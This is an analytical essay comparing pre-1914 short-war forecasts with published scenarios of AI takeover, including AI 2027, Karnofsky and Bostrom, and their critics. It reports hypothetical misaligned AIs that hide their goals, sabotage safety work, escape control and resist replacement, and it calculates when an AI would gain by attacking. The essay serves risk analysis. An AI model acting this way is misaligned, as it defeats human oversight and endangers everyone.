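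In all three quick victories, the opening attack succeeded and the beaten side had no good way to carry on. In 1866 Bismarck also made it easy for Austria to stop by taking none of its territory for Prussia. Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground on the first morning, and its opponents accepted a ceasefire within the week, but Israel was fighting Egypt again by 1969. Napoleon in 1812 and Russia in 2022 expected the enemy government to give in once they had threatened or taken its capital, but it did not. scndsource argues that governments find it easier to count an enemy's weapons than to judge how much the enemy will endure.

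### The lesson of 1914 in 1940

French and British leaders went to war in September 1939 determined not to repeat the mistakes of 1914, and they expected a long war. They thought they would win it because they had more money, ships and raw materials than Germany. They planned to hold their front, blockade the enemy and attack in 1941 or later. France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of modern forts along the German border, and trained its army for carefully prepared battles in which infantry advanced behind heavy artillery fire. On 4 April 1940 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, said that Hitler had "missed the bus" by not attacking earlier.

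The Allies were confident of winning a long war, while German optimism was about a short one. Hitler and his generals, like Schlieffen before them, feared that Germany would lose a long war, and many of the generals doubted that it could win a short one either. Hitler also remembered the shell shortage of 1914 and gave ammunition priority in the winter of 1939–40, which he would hardly have needed to do for a six-week campaign.

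The Allied commander, General Maurice Gamelin, expected the Germans to come through central Belgium again, and the first German plans were fairly close to that. When the Germans attacked on 10 May, he sent his best mobile troops north to meet them, including an army he might have kept in reserve. Meanwhile, most of the German tanks were driving through the Ardennes, where the French had posted some of their weakest divisions. The French command thought the Germans would need more than a week to bring up enough guns to cross the Meuse, as they would have in 1918. The Germans crossed near Sedan on 13 May, the fourth day, using dive-bombers in place of much of the artillery.

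As in 1914, there had been warnings. In a 1938 exercise, General André-Gaston Prételat estimated that the Germans could reach the Meuse in 60 hours, but his superiors thought him too pessimistic. Allied pilots saw the columns in the forest, but headquarters gave their reports too little weight. By 20 May German tanks had reached the Channel coast and cut off the armies in Belgium. Most of the British troops escaped by sea from Dunkirk. The Germans entered Paris on 14 June, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

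The lesson of 1914 was still partly true in 1940. Prepared positions could stop an attack, and the French fought well along the Somme in June, but by then it was too late. The French had learned that defenders could always bring up reserves faster than attackers could advance, which was true when the attackers walked. In 1940 German tanks reached the rear before the French could form a new line, and Gamelin had already sent his reserve army to the Netherlands.

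The Allies were right that the war would be long, but France fell in six weeks because its leaders had not allowed for a campaign that could defeat them before the long war began. Britain fought on, though many people thought its chances were poor. An essay in American Heritage argues that a rational calculation in June 1940 would have led the British to make peace, and that overestimating one's chances can therefore be a blessing. *Fortune Favours the Bold* makes a similar case, using a computer simulation of states at war to show that overconfidence can be an advantage. This is a fair objection to treating all optimism as error, though Britain also had the Channel, a strong navy and hopes of American help.

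In 1940 the Germans beat in six weeks the French army that had held them for four years in the First World War. They thought the Soviet army much worse and expected another quick victory. When they invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, they had provided winter clothing for only part of their force. The war there lasted until May 1945, but on 3 July 1941 Franz Halder, the chief of the army's General Staff, wrote in his diary that it was probably no exaggeration to say that the campaign had been won within two weeks.

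## What forecasts of a fast AI takeover claim

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) forecast a conflict in which the attacker really would win quickly and for good. The attacker would be a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Companies train AI models on many examples and tasks instead of programming goals into them, and they cannot reliably check which goals a model has ended up with. In Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such a system to a call center worker who seems to want to solve the caller's problem but may have learned, from how he is paid, to care more about protecting himself.

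An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining control over humanity against its will. Takeoff is the growth of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize these terms with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He also defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

An AI takeover need not happen at the same speed as the takeoff before it. An AI might surpass every human expert within months but then need years to gain control of factories and armies. AI might also improve slowly for decades, spread through the whole economy, and then seize power in a day.

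### Winning by intelligence or by numbers

Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it fell in between. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. In his example of a takeover, an AI becomes good at improving itself and prepares in secret while it appears to cooperate. It acts openly only when humans can no longer stop it, perhaps with a strike that wipes them out, so the open conflict would end almost as soon as it began. He offered this as an illustration and gave it no date or probability, and he admits in his book's preface that many of its points are probably wrong.

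Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks AI could win without being more intelligent than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he reasoned from the cost of computing. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same machines to run an enormous number of copies. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second:

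10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers. The number depends heavily on the inputs. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and says that its central estimates, which put human-level AI later, would give more copies.

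In Karnofsky's account, humans could still switch off the servers, so the AIs need property of their own where they can safely run computers and make equipment. They might get it through human allies, whom they could pay, deceive or threaten, or by hiding what they were doing on a company's machines. Until then they mostly behave well, and people go on installing more of them. Karnofsky compares them to a population that avoids hopeless local revolts and waits for a chance to rise together.

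He asks readers to assume that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and argues only that they could succeed. He doesn't estimate how likely this is or how long it would take.

### Staying inside the company or escaping

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the most detailed story of a takeover and describes the following years almost month by month. By early 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has AI systems that can do nearly all its programming. These speed up research into better AI, and by the end of the year the newest systems surpass the best humans at every mental task. In the autumn, safety researchers find signs that the company's best system, Agent-4, is sabotaging their work. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

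Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and does not try to escape. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more and more authority. By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising leading members of the American government, and humans are losing their last plausible chance of keeping control. Over the next two years Agent-5 and a Chinese AI, which also has goals its makers did not intend, help their governments build special zones where AI directs the factories. In 2029 the two countries end their arms race by replacing both systems with one that the two AIs designed together for their own ends. In mid-2030 this system releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, most within hours.

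The story has a second ending, in which the committee slows down, the company builds a safer system and humans keep control. In a podcast interview, Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster and one of the writers, said the group had tried to write a hopeful ending that didn't depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but could not make one realistic.

Lifland also explained why Agent-4 does not escape. The leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an AI that escaped would have little computing power and might get caught. An AI that stays can help build its successor and influence the people who run the country. He thought escape made more sense for an AI that could not pass its goals on to the next system.

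In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a story in which an AI escapes. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training a model named Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes made for a video version and notes that Sable in the book works on a large set of math problems and reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, which the most powerful current models do not do. Sable secretly escapes the company's control and carries out a plan to take over the world within months. The plan leads to a pandemic in several waves, so the killing takes longer than in *AI 2027*.

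### Forecast or illustration

Kokotajlo's group called their scenario a "best guess" and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They based it on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They were much less sure about events after 2026, and thought AI abilities could grow up to about five times faster or slower during 2027 than the scenario describes. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but thought it more likely than not that it would arrive later.

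They were less sure of the details, including the killing of everyone, than of the loss of control. Lifland recalled giving Agent-4's particular goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He also thinks a misaligned AI in control would be less than 50 percent likely to kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. When the group wrote the story, many of them put that chance close to 50 percent.

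Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with methods like today's, everyone will die. But they offer the Sable story only as an example of how this could happen, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, notes on Astral Codex Ten that they say nobody can know which way it would happen.

| Account | Growth in ability | Hidden preparation | From first open move to outcome | Offered as |
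|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably years or less | Until humans can't stop it | Possibly a single strike | Illustration |
| Cold Takes | Human level is enough | Until the AIs can win together | No estimate | Argument that AI could win |
| *AI 2027* | About a year | About two and a half years | Hours for most people | Best guess among many possible futures |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Sudden, in one new model | Months | Several waves of a pandemic | Example of an outcome they think almost certain |

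### Why the open attack would be short

All four accounts rely on concealment. An AI that can choose its moment will wait until it is very likely to win, so any attack that people saw would probably be short. This explains how a misaligned AI could be in control for years and still defeat humanity in hours. But an AI that had to act early might face a much longer fight. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 considers a coup in December 2027 but holds back because humans could probably still cut its power.

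A takeover would come as a surprise because the AI systems would have concealed their intentions. People who have seen no treachery for years have no reason to prepare for it, and in *AI 2027* they trust the AIs more with each week that passes without trouble. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as AI systems caught stealing or lying, but doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. He points out that people in revolutions and civil wars also go from not fighting to fighting quite suddenly.

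Many copies of one AI might share the same goals and act together everywhere at once, whereas an army has to persuade and coordinate people with different interests. Karnofsky thinks AIs run by different companies and governments would not balance each other if they were willing to work together against people. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems have somewhat different goals but bargain to avoid fighting each other.

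New weapons would shorten the fighting further. Bostrom imagined an AI that could invent weapons cheap and quick to build and stronger than any human army. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs with human skills could also do the research for such weapons, or find ways to disable armies' existing equipment.

An AI that meant to survive without people would also need robots to run its power stations and make its chips, which is the main reason the system in *AI 2027* waits until 2030. By the end of 2028 the special zones are producing a million robots a month, and most of their new capacity goes into building more factories. *AI 2027* estimates that such an economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it could trade with the human economy, which takes about twenty years to double. It bases this partly on the fact that car factories make their own weight in cars in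 less than a year.

Douthat thought this part was too fast. He said that even with perfect designs, someone has to find land and supplies, and he would have bet on five to ten years before factories were producing large numbers of robot plumbers. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go much faster, because governments in an arms race would remove the legal obstacles. He gave the example of a president whose AI advisers promise to transform the economy in one year if he removes those obstacles and in ten if he does not, while China is doing the same thing.

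### Gaining power over years

Other writers expect humans to lose control gradually. Karnofsky refers his readers to *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that describes two ways this could happen. In the first, without any attack, companies and governments hand more decisions to AI systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of actual safety, until people can no longer control their own institutions. In the second, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy, and a war or natural disaster then sets off a chain of failures from which humans cannot recover.

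Christiano's second version ends abruptly, which makes it harder to distinguish from the fast forecasts. Much of the takeover in *AI 2027* is gradual too. Between 2027 and 2030, officials still hold their posts and sign the orders but nearly always do what the AI recommends. The takeover could be dated to the end of 2027, when humans lose control, or to mid-2030, when the AI attacks.

The outcome might also differ if several companies were leading AI development. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only one month behind. Lifland thinks competition would make it harder for one company or its AI to take control of a government, although a small lead might grow quickly during a fast takeoff. He is unsure whether several misaligned AIs would cooperate.

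### What changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI would match the best human experts at nearly every mental task by 2028. By the end of 2025, he had moved this median date to about 2030. The group also forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which is AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than do without it. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

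In August the AI Futures Project again moved its forecasts slightly earlier. It judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The project also marked some of its predictions wrong, including one that China would merge its AI companies' work by mid-2026.

The update added a simple way to estimate the date from how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the speedup, the method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo thought that programmers at AI companies now worked twice as fast with AI, that the doubling time was five months, and that the milestone would need a speedup of 20:

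months to wait = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

This points to the spring of 2028. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the current speedup is 1.04, from a study by the testing organization METR. With that figure, the same calculation gives about 44 months, or the spring of 2030. The forecast therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how useful AI is to programmers today. The other two methods in the update, which use AI companies' revenue and the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident.

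The takeoff also looks slower than in the story, where AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year. An earlier post by the AI Futures Project estimated that this stage would take one year on Kokotajlo's settings, or 1.75 years with one setting changed to match Lifland's. Lifland told Filan that his median was two years, with about a one-in-five chance of more than ten. In August the group changed its model to include the time needed to train a new AI with improved methods, which slowed the modeled takeoff somewhat. Kokotajlo and Lifland then both adjusted their personal forecasts to be faster than the model's.

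The dates in the forecasts now also depend explicitly on developers going as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing them down. Some of the group had already been assuming this.

All these revisions change estimates of how fast AI's abilities will grow, but leave alone how long a misaligned AI would hide its goals and how quickly it could defeat humanity. When Filan asked why the AI in the story waits more than two years to attack, Lifland said the group had not thought much about the exact timing.

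## Whether those forecasts repeat the errors of 1914

Forecasts of a fast AI takeover resemble the German war plan of 1914 in that an attacker prepares during peacetime, strikes hard and wins before the other side can organize. The German attack failed at the Marne, and the defenders then had time to bring up reserves, make shells and gain allies. A misaligned AI might fail in the same way, in which case the people who expect it to win within hours or months are repeating the German planners' mistake.

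No one seems to have published a long comparison of AI takeover forecasts with the short-war forecasts made before 1914. People who mention 1914 in discussions of AI are usually making a different point. Breaking Defense reported that Lieutenant General Michael Groen, director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told an online forum that his worries began in 1914. But he meant outdated methods of command, which he compared to lancers riding at machine guns. A comparison of the forecasts therefore has to borrow arguments made for other purposes. The most useful come from critics of *AI 2027* and from scholars of war who have written about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.

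### The odds of a long plan

The German plan needed several successes in a row. The army had to take Liège, cross Belgium, get round the French flank, destroy the French army by about the fortieth day and reach the east before Russia was ready. The AI in *AI 2027* also needs several. It has to hide its goals, win the trust of two governments, acquire factories that run without people, develop a weapon, release it unnoticed and deal with the survivors.

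Suppose that each of six steps has an 80 percent chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all six work is:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

A planner who felt fairly sure of every step would still fail about three times in four. This is a reason to doubt any detailed story of victory, because each added detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen.

An attacker with several plans does better. If it has three separate routes with these odds and needs only one of them to work, its chance is:

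1 − (1 − 0.26)³ ≈ 0.60

This assumes that the routes fail independently, which they probably would not. Every route might depend on staying hidden and on having robots to keep the power stations running. If the three routes share two of their six steps, the chance falls to about 51 percent. The odds of each step matter even more, as the table shows.

| Chance that each step works | One route | Three independent routes | Three routes that share two steps |
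|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 13% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| 95% | 74% | 98% | 90% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A skeptic who puts each step at 60 percent and imagines one route will give the AI a 5 percent chance of succeeding, while a forecaster who puts each step at 95 percent and imagines three routes will give it 98 percent.

The calculation also assumes that a failed step ends the attempt. If the AI could quietly retry each failed step once, the chance of completing a step would rise from 80 to 96 percent, and a single route would succeed 78 percent of the time. Moltke had only one chance to march on Paris, but an AI could repeat a failed step as long as nobody noticed the failure. If people did notice, every route might close at once.

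Germany had only one war plan in August 1914, because the General Staff had dropped its eastern plan the year before. Writers who expect an AI to win usually think it would have many ways to do so. The AI researcher Abram Demski argued, in reply to a critic of *AI 2027*, that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any a person could describe. If so, refuting one scenario does little to show that people are safe. But this argument is no evidence of how well the undescribed methods would work, and a believer could use it to answer any objection.

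James Fearon, whose model of bargaining explains why optimistic rivals may fail to settle, doubts that anyone could calculate such odds. The main example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a surprise attack meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. This would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and no one can rehearse it against the real enemy. Fearon cannot see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. Schlieffen's staff at least had exercises, though these too depended on the assumptions of the officers who set them.

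Fearon also objects to arguments in which AI can do anything physics allows, since no policy could answer them. He compares them to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He proposes some limits on what AI could do. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose where to attack, no AI can predict the choice before he gives the order. Nor can an AI forecast a war reliably without data from similar wars. But Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, a power he considers fanciful.

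### Defenses missing from the scenario

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a reply to *AI 2027* in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay and answered it in the comments. Buterin expected superhuman AI later than the scenario does, but he set that dispute aside. He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses hardly change, even though doctors in the same scenario can cure cancer and even aging by 2029.

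Buterin dealt first with the biological attack that kills most people. He estimated that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, and that telling infected people at once could cut it by a factor of 3. Even a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these measures would reduce the spread by a factor of 18. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. The measures would lower that to one or fewer, so the outbreak would not grow. Buterin also thought constant testing for unfamiliar viruses would expose a disease meant to spread quietly.

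This calculation multiplies guesses, much as the takeover scenarios do. An engineered disease might spread more easily than measles, and all the defenses would have to be in place before the attack. Buterin conceded that they would not stop drones the size of mosquitoes. He claimed only that the AI probably would not win cleanly. He thought that a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already held a strong position from attacking.

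Buterin was more optimistic about computer security than most experts, as he acknowledged. He argued that an attacker who alone had a superhuman tool for finding software flaws would find a great many at first, but that once developers had such tools too, they could find the flaws before releasing their programs. He supported this with a decline in errors per thousand lines of carefully written code, but this is weak evidence because it came from a survey compiled by an AI model. Against manipulation, he wanted people to have their own AI assistants to warn them of tricks. Equipping politicians, officials and programmers might be enough at first.

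He set three conditions for this. Local authorities must run some of the world's police and defense systems, so that the hostile AI does not control them all. The AI must be unable to disable every country's defenses at once by hacking. And it must not control the news so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

In 1914 the French defense also relied on the railways behind the front, which the attackers had underestimated. But those railways already existed and Joffre only had to use them, whereas governments would still have to buy and install most of the defenses that Buterin describes. General Michel's attempt to guard the Belgian border showed how hard it can be to win support for a defensive plan, even one aimed at the right threat.

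### Opponents who adapt, supplies and other powers

Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the most direct use of military history. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the university's research center Perry World House, he argues that intelligence and speed would both bring smaller advantages in war than people expect.

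Intelligence has limits because opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect planner will sometimes lose. Weisiger's example is the German victory of 1940. If the Allies had understood the attack through the Ardennes sooner, they could have cut off the German tanks. An AI might identify the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Weisiger also expects a new military AI to have blind spots that a determined enemy could exploit, because present-day AI solves hard problems but also makes basic mistakes.

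Speed has limits because enemies find answers to each new weapon. In Ukraine, both armies have countered drones with jamming and simple nets. Weapons that give one side an advantage also become the other side's main targets, so an army must keep replacing them. The armies of 1914 learned within six weeks that they could fight only as long as their supplies lasted, and an AI, however fast it thinks, can likewise fight only as long as it has drones and shells.

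Fearon expects AI to favor the defender in ordinary land war. Attacking troops have to leave cover to take ground, as French infantry did in August 1914, so better sensors and more accurate weapons probably help the defenders shooting at them more than they help the attackers.

Skeptics of fast takeover also point to how long complicated machines take to build. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. AlphaZero, a computer program, mastered the board game Go in about a day by playing against itself, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. An engineer has to build a new factory to find out whether it works. This argument is strong against stories in which an AI invents and makes new weapons within weeks, but weaker against *AI 2027*, in which the AI does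 not strike until governments have given it more than two years to build robots and factories.

Other countries may also join in. German leaders hoped in 1914 that Belgium would give way and Britain would stay out, but both fought. Buterin expects similar resistance, arguing that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit the world's buildings with air filters and sensors.

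The result might depend on whose side the other AIs took. Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who have studied how small groups might use AI to seize power, disagreed about this in the discussion below Buterin's essay. Davidson pointed out that a misaligned AI could make a deal with people and expose the others. People could offer it a contract that courts would enforce, while AIs plotting to break the law would have trouble trusting one another's promises, which is why revolutionaries often turn on each other. Finnveden thought the AIs would more likely cooperate and divide the spoils, because people probably would not offer them a large share of the world's future resources. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, thought no deal with a superintelligent AI would last once it stopped needing people.

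Fearon and Weisiger both write about countries that use AI against other countries. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own initiative. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist with a chapter in the same collection, sets aside the case of an AI that starts a war by itself because he thinks it unlikely in the near term and avoidable. Their arguments apply less well to an AI that already runs much of the defender's government. Joffre could move his troops to Paris because French railwaymen obeyed him, and the Battle of the Marne would probably have ended differently if they had secretly worked for Moltke.

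### How Kokotajlo answered

Kokotajlo conceded part of Buterin's case. He thought real events would be less tidy than the scenario, perhaps closer to a messy war than to one decisive strike. His group had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short. But he still thought people would be in a grim position if the first superintelligent AI were hostile and the American government trusted it.

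His main answer was that the defenses would come from the same AIs that people needed protection from. He imagined that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs would absorb, ally with or crush their competitors. Then nobody else could invent a device to protect people against new diseases, and the leading AIs could quietly neglect the defensive projects that might stop them while funding many others and looking responsible.

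Davidson suggested that the company test its AI by asking it for the fifty best defensive projects and asking human experts for their own list. If the AI missed a very good idea, its makers would have grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could list reforms to stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and OpenAI would probably not be carrying out the best of them, yet the public does not conclude that OpenAI is evil. Finnveden objected that a company has far more power over its own AIs than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI, but in his scenario the leaders trust it and only a few junior employees have doubts.

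They also disagreed about how much a lead of a few months would matter. Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly AI at a rival company could prepare defenses against any particular attack. But he feared that a rival six months behind would lose, and said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. He expected that the work of making an AI trustworthy would put a company more than three months behind. Davidson thought six months would matter little, since factories and equipment take years to spread through an economy. This resembles the dispute over how long the Germans had before Russia was ready, which also depended on how fast the slower side could prepare.

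Kokotajlo's answer about ordinary fighting was that even if France protected its power grid and networks against every hacker, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies. Most defenders in 1914 had allies of roughly their own strength, whereas in *AI 2027* the two largest powers are both on the attacker's side, although their leaders don't know it.

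On other points, Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin. He agreed that it was dangerous to rely on building one dominant AI and hoping it would be loyal, that blanket hostility to publicly available models carried risks, and that a slower arrival of superhuman AI would leave more time for defenses. His group later found that progress was running somewhat behind the scenario, which slightly strengthens Buterin's case.

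Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, in which misaligned AIs fail to take over even after convincing political leaders to trust them. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defenses and when. This is a reasonable test, much like asking a staff officer to work out his train timetable. But if Buterin failed, that would not show that the takeover was likely, because a successful defense can be hard to describe in advance, just as few people before 1914 could have predicted the details of the Marne.

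The disagreement is mainly about whether the defenders would have capable AI they could trust. If they did, the lessons of 1914 about reserves, adaptation and supply would apply fairly well. If every advanced AI were working against them, they would lose most of the advantages that saved France.

### Attackers' hopes and other people's warnings

The optimists of 1914 were mostly judging their own chances. Van Evera quotes General August von Keim, the founder of Germany's Army League, who called the offensive "the only way of insuring victory". Officers like him wanted larger armies, and their careers depended on their plans. People who forecast an AI takeover, like Bloch, are describing an attack they want to prevent. The motives that lead attackers to overrate their chances are therefore not a reason to expect the same mistake from people who fear the attack.

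Warnings can be exaggerated too. The cult of the offensive included fear of other armies as well as faith in one's own. Joffre warned his government how much territory France would lose to an attacker with each day's delay, and he probably overstated the danger. German officers also overestimated the Russian army. The elder Moltke was trying to get a bill passed when he predicted a war of seven or thirty years, and people who warn about AI also want money, laws and attention. Their motives differ from Keim's, but readers still have to check each step of their reasoning.

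The two sides in 1914 were also close to equal, so neither could end the war quickly. Takeover forecasts describe an AI that is far stronger than its opponents. Wars between very unequal armies have often been short, as when American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. Weisiger cites the Iraq War as evidence that an unprepared army should not fight a modern one in open battle.

But superior strength does not always bring control. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, who have kept outsiders away with Stone Age weapons. But India has never tried to conquer the island, and the Americans wanted to leave working governments behind. An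 AI that wanted only land, power and factories would not need anyone's consent, so the difficulties of occupation would restrain it much less than they would restrain a state.

A forecaster can also be wrong about how long a war will last and right about who will win. Nearly all of Belgium fell within a few months in 1914 and stayed under occupation for four years while the war went on. If a conflict with AI took five years instead of a few hours, people would have more chances to notice their mistakes, build defenses and find allies, but they could still lose. The record of 1914 is better evidence against a fast takeover than against an eventual one.

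### An AI that strikes too early

An AI might also make this mistake itself, overrating its chances as Moltke's staff did and attacking before it was ready. The forecasts of a short open conflict assume that the AI would wait for good odds, so they depend heavily on whether it would judge those odds correctly and whether it could safely wait.

Suppose that an AI has a 26 percent chance of success now, and would have a 60 percent chance in a year's time because it had found more routes. Let *d* be the chance that its makers discover, retrain or replace it during that year, which it counts as complete failure. Its chances are:

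attack now: 0.26

wait: (1 − *d*) × 0.60

Waiting is better unless *d* is above about 0.57. An AI whose makers trusted it would therefore usually wait, unlike the German generals of 1914, who thought their odds were getting worse every year. But companies replace their models often. A model that expected a successor with different goals would expect to lose its chance, much as Moltke's staff did when it looked ahead to 1917. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids this problem by designing its own successor.

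This calculation also assumes that the AI knows its own odds. Fearon's argument about untested plans applies to an AI as much as to a general, since an AI could not rehearse the defeat of humanity. A careful AI would allow for this and hold back, so among many AI systems the careless ones would act first. Suppose that twenty systems each have a 30 percent chance of winning, that each misjudges this chance by a different amount, and that none will attack unless it puts its chance at 70 percent or more. Any system that attacks must have overrated its chance by at least 40 points, and it would fail seven times in ten.

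Finnveden considered whether AIs might bungle a takeover as easily as people might bungle their precautions. He had not thought about it much, but his first answer was that companies would keep making AIs smarter until the AIs stopped making such mistakes. On that view, the stage of overconfident AIs may soon pass. It could still be valuable, because a failed attack would give people a warning they usually don't get in the scenarios.

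People might not learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the same essay, noted that governments had not shut down risky virus research even after Covid. RAND analysts (2026) expect that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of life as companies connect more AI systems to the economy. If so, officials might mistake an early takeover attempt for another accident, much as many European officers drew a misleading lesson from Manchuria.

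### Governments that expect the winner to take all

The closest parallel to the cult of the offensive may be the belief that the first country to build advanced AI will dominate the others for good. Governments hold this belief about their own prospects. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the AI Race". According to RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that the prize is that large and concludes that each side will launch an unsafe system rather than let the other go first.

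The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects this belief to calls for a new Manhattan Project and to calls for military action to stop anyone from building AGI. Mateusz notes that a commission advising the American Congress has recommended such a project. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz judged in early 2025 that China's government was more interested in particular uses of AI. An American project might therefore prompt China to start racing for AGI.

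He separates four claims that supporters of a race tend to run together:

- A technology could exist that gave one superpower complete dominance.
- American dominance would be good.
- The United States can build such a technology soon.
- Trying to build it is the best American policy even after rivals react.

The planners of 1914 were weakest on the equivalent of the last claim. They worked out their own train timetables in great detail but gave much less thought to how Britain would respond to the invasion of Belgium.

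Some evidence suggests that people become more aggressive when they believe AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who held this belief wanted a more forceful response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Presidents may not act as players in an exercise recommend, but the result resembles the pressure on ministers in July 1914.

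Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked when a state might attack a rival to stop it from developing AGI. The related RAND study, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, concluded that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the changes will be rapid and the first country's lead will last. Jagow's fear of the enlarged Russian army in July 1914 followed the same reasoning.

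Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than the real pace of progress. Citing Blainey, he says that wars do not start by accident, so someone has to decide that an attack is worthwhile. Weisiger similarly thinks military AI would unsettle international politics only if leaders believed exaggerated claims about what it could immediately do.

Some military writing encourages such claims. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a war between armies run by AGI in which "every nanosecond matters" and the side that pauses for human decisions has its forces shattered. Another article, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, includes a scenario in which American and Chinese systems destroy nearly all advanced technology within hours. Joffre warned of miles lost for each day of delay, but these writers worry about delays of fractions of a second, which would leave a president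 even less time to doubt the figures than the ministers of 1914 had.

Fearon thinks the belief in a decisive first-mover advantage is mostly wrong, mainly because of nuclear weapons, which did not exist in 1914. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. A country that got rich through AGI could not safely conquer a nuclear rival either. Moltke feared that a larger Russian army would one day march on Berlin. American and Chinese leaders have much less reason to fear an invasion, provided they can keep some of their nuclear weapons safe from a surprise attack.

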